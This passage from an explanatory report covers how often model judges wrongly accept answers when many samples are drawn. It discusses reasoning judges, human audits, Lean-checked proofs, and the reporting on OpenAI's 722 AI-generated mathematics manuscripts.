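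*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) works out what happens when some samples are right. Let $c$ be the probability that a sample is correct and $f$ the judge's false-positive rate. The judge accepts a correct sample with probability $Se$, so a sample is both correct and accepted with probability $a = c\,Se$. It is accepted at all with probability $s = a + f(1-c)$. If a program picks one of the accepted samples at random, the chance of ending up with a correct answer after $N$ samples is

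$$\frac{a}{s}\,\bigl[1 - (1-s)^N\bigr]$$

The expression in brackets is the chance that the judge accepts at least one sample, and $a/s$ is the share of accepted samples that are correct. The table applies the formula to a question that a model answers correctly 2% of the time, with a judge that accepts every correct answer.

| Samples | At least one is correct | Chosen answer correct, 10% of wrong ones accepted | Chosen answer correct, 1% of wrong ones accepted |
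|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 20 | 33% | 16% | 30% |
| 100 | 87% | 17% | 64% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 17% | 67% |

More samples soon stop helping because, as explained earlier, they don't raise the share of accepted answers that are correct. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that accuracy levelled off before 100 samples with both majority voting and selection by a reward model (a model trained to score answers), even though the samples nearly always included a correct answer.

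Accepted answers are also less trustworthy on harder questions. If a model is right half the time, a judge with a 10% false-positive rate is wrong about 9% of the answers it accepts. If the model is right 2% of the time, 83% of the accepted answers are wrong. An answer that passes only after many rejected attempts is therefore more likely to be a false positive. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves this and confirms it with human experts. In the same paper, model judges that rechecked the accepted answers underestimated the problem.

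Incomplete automatic tests for programs can have the same weakness. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), programs that passed the ordinary tests but had hidden bugs became more common as the number of attempts grew. If a faulty program does enough harm relative to the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts is zero.

Choosing the sample with the highest score has a similar problem, because a judge that does fairly well on pairs can still be poor at picking the right answer out of 20. Suppose a judge's scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, with the average for right answers one standard deviation higher. The judge then scores a right answer above a wrong one 76% of the time. But if only one of 20 answers is right, it gets the highest score only about 23% of the time, because one of the 19 wrong answers often scores unusually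 high.

### Better judges and reference answers

Judges improve when they reason before giving a verdict. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested small Qwen3 models with and without reasoning on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. They showed every pair in both orders. Reasoning raised the average accuracy of the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, from 79% to 90% across the four types of task. When the order changed, that model's verdict stayed the same 91% of the time with reasoning and 83% without.

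Reference answers helped less, raising the average to 85%. They came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet rather than a verified answer key, so the comparison may understate how much a reliable key would help. When a question has a short, definite answer, a correct key removes most of the need for judgment. It helps less with open-ended work, as the Polish examination showed.

Written criteria worked better than reasoning on safety questions, where the judge has to apply a set policy, but they made Tapwal and colleagues' judges more vulnerable to padding. Even with reasoning, the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) stayed below 50% on the difficult chat questions. Tu and colleagues argue that a model that can't tell whether an answer is correct is unlikely to assess the reasoning reliably, since checking the steps usually takes more skill. If so, a judge is least reliable on the problems that are hardest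 for the models under test.

Asking the same judge several times helps only with errors that vary from one verdict to the next. If each wrong answer has an independent 10% chance of passing each time, a majority of three verdicts lets through only 2.8%. But if the judge passes the same tenth of the wrong answers every time, the majority still lets through 10%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* warns that repeated verdicts on one answer are not independent, so the real improvement is likely to be smaller than in the first case.

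### Human audits

People can check a random sample of a judge's verdicts with a fraction of the work of grading every answer. To measure a false-positive rate of about 10% to within 4 percentage points, they need around 216 wrong answers. If only a quarter of the model's answers are wrong, they must check more than 800 answers to find that many.

The sample has to include both accepted and rejected answers, because the accepted ones alone can't show how many right answers the judge rejects. If a program uses the judge to choose one answer per question, people should also audit the chosen answers separately, because a judge that is right about 90% of all answers can still be wrong about most of those it chooses.

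An audit that finds no mistakes does not rule out wrong answers among those the judge accepted. If 3% of accepted answers are wrong, a random sample of 100 will contain no wrong answers about 5% of the time. Fluent writing can also mislead auditors on a first reading, as it did the Polish committee, so they need enough time and expertise to check the steps. Hiding the judge's decision and the name of the model that wrote the answer keeps both from influencing the auditors.

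### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can replace the judge for part of the work, and its result doesn't depend on how well a proof reads. It would reject the flawed group theory argument described earlier because that argument assumed, without proof, that certain subgroups don't overlap.

Even a careful informal check can let through many false proofs when a model attempts thousands of problems. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, all from an unreleased model, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model. If, for example, 3,600 attempts had failed and an informal check had wrongly accepted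 2% of them, 72 false proofs would have passed.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's mathematics papers had a Lean version. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day or so because of a sign error in one of them, and revised 14 others. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found it in an internal audit. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks that some of the proofs Lean has not checked contain errors, possibly serious ones.

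A model judge is a poor substitute for an expert audit or a formal proof. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) reports that when its writer asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the best-known results, the model called it "a serious hallucination". Without an audit or a formal proof, nobody can tell whether the model found a real error or rejected a valid argument because the claim was surprising. The article also mentions a mathematician who found one of the papers unintelligible, which is a fair criticism of the writing but doesn't show that the proof is wrong.

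As with FrontierMath Erdős, people still have to check the formal statements and decide how much of the proofs is new. Lean would also accept a proof the model copied from an old paper, so its check shows that the steps are valid but not that the model worked them out.

Most questions outside mathematics and programming have no formal version that a program can check. For example, no program can prove that a legal judgment applies the right provision or that Toyota first came to the United States in 1957. Testers still need reliable reference answers for such questions, or human experts who check a random sample of the model judge's verdicts.
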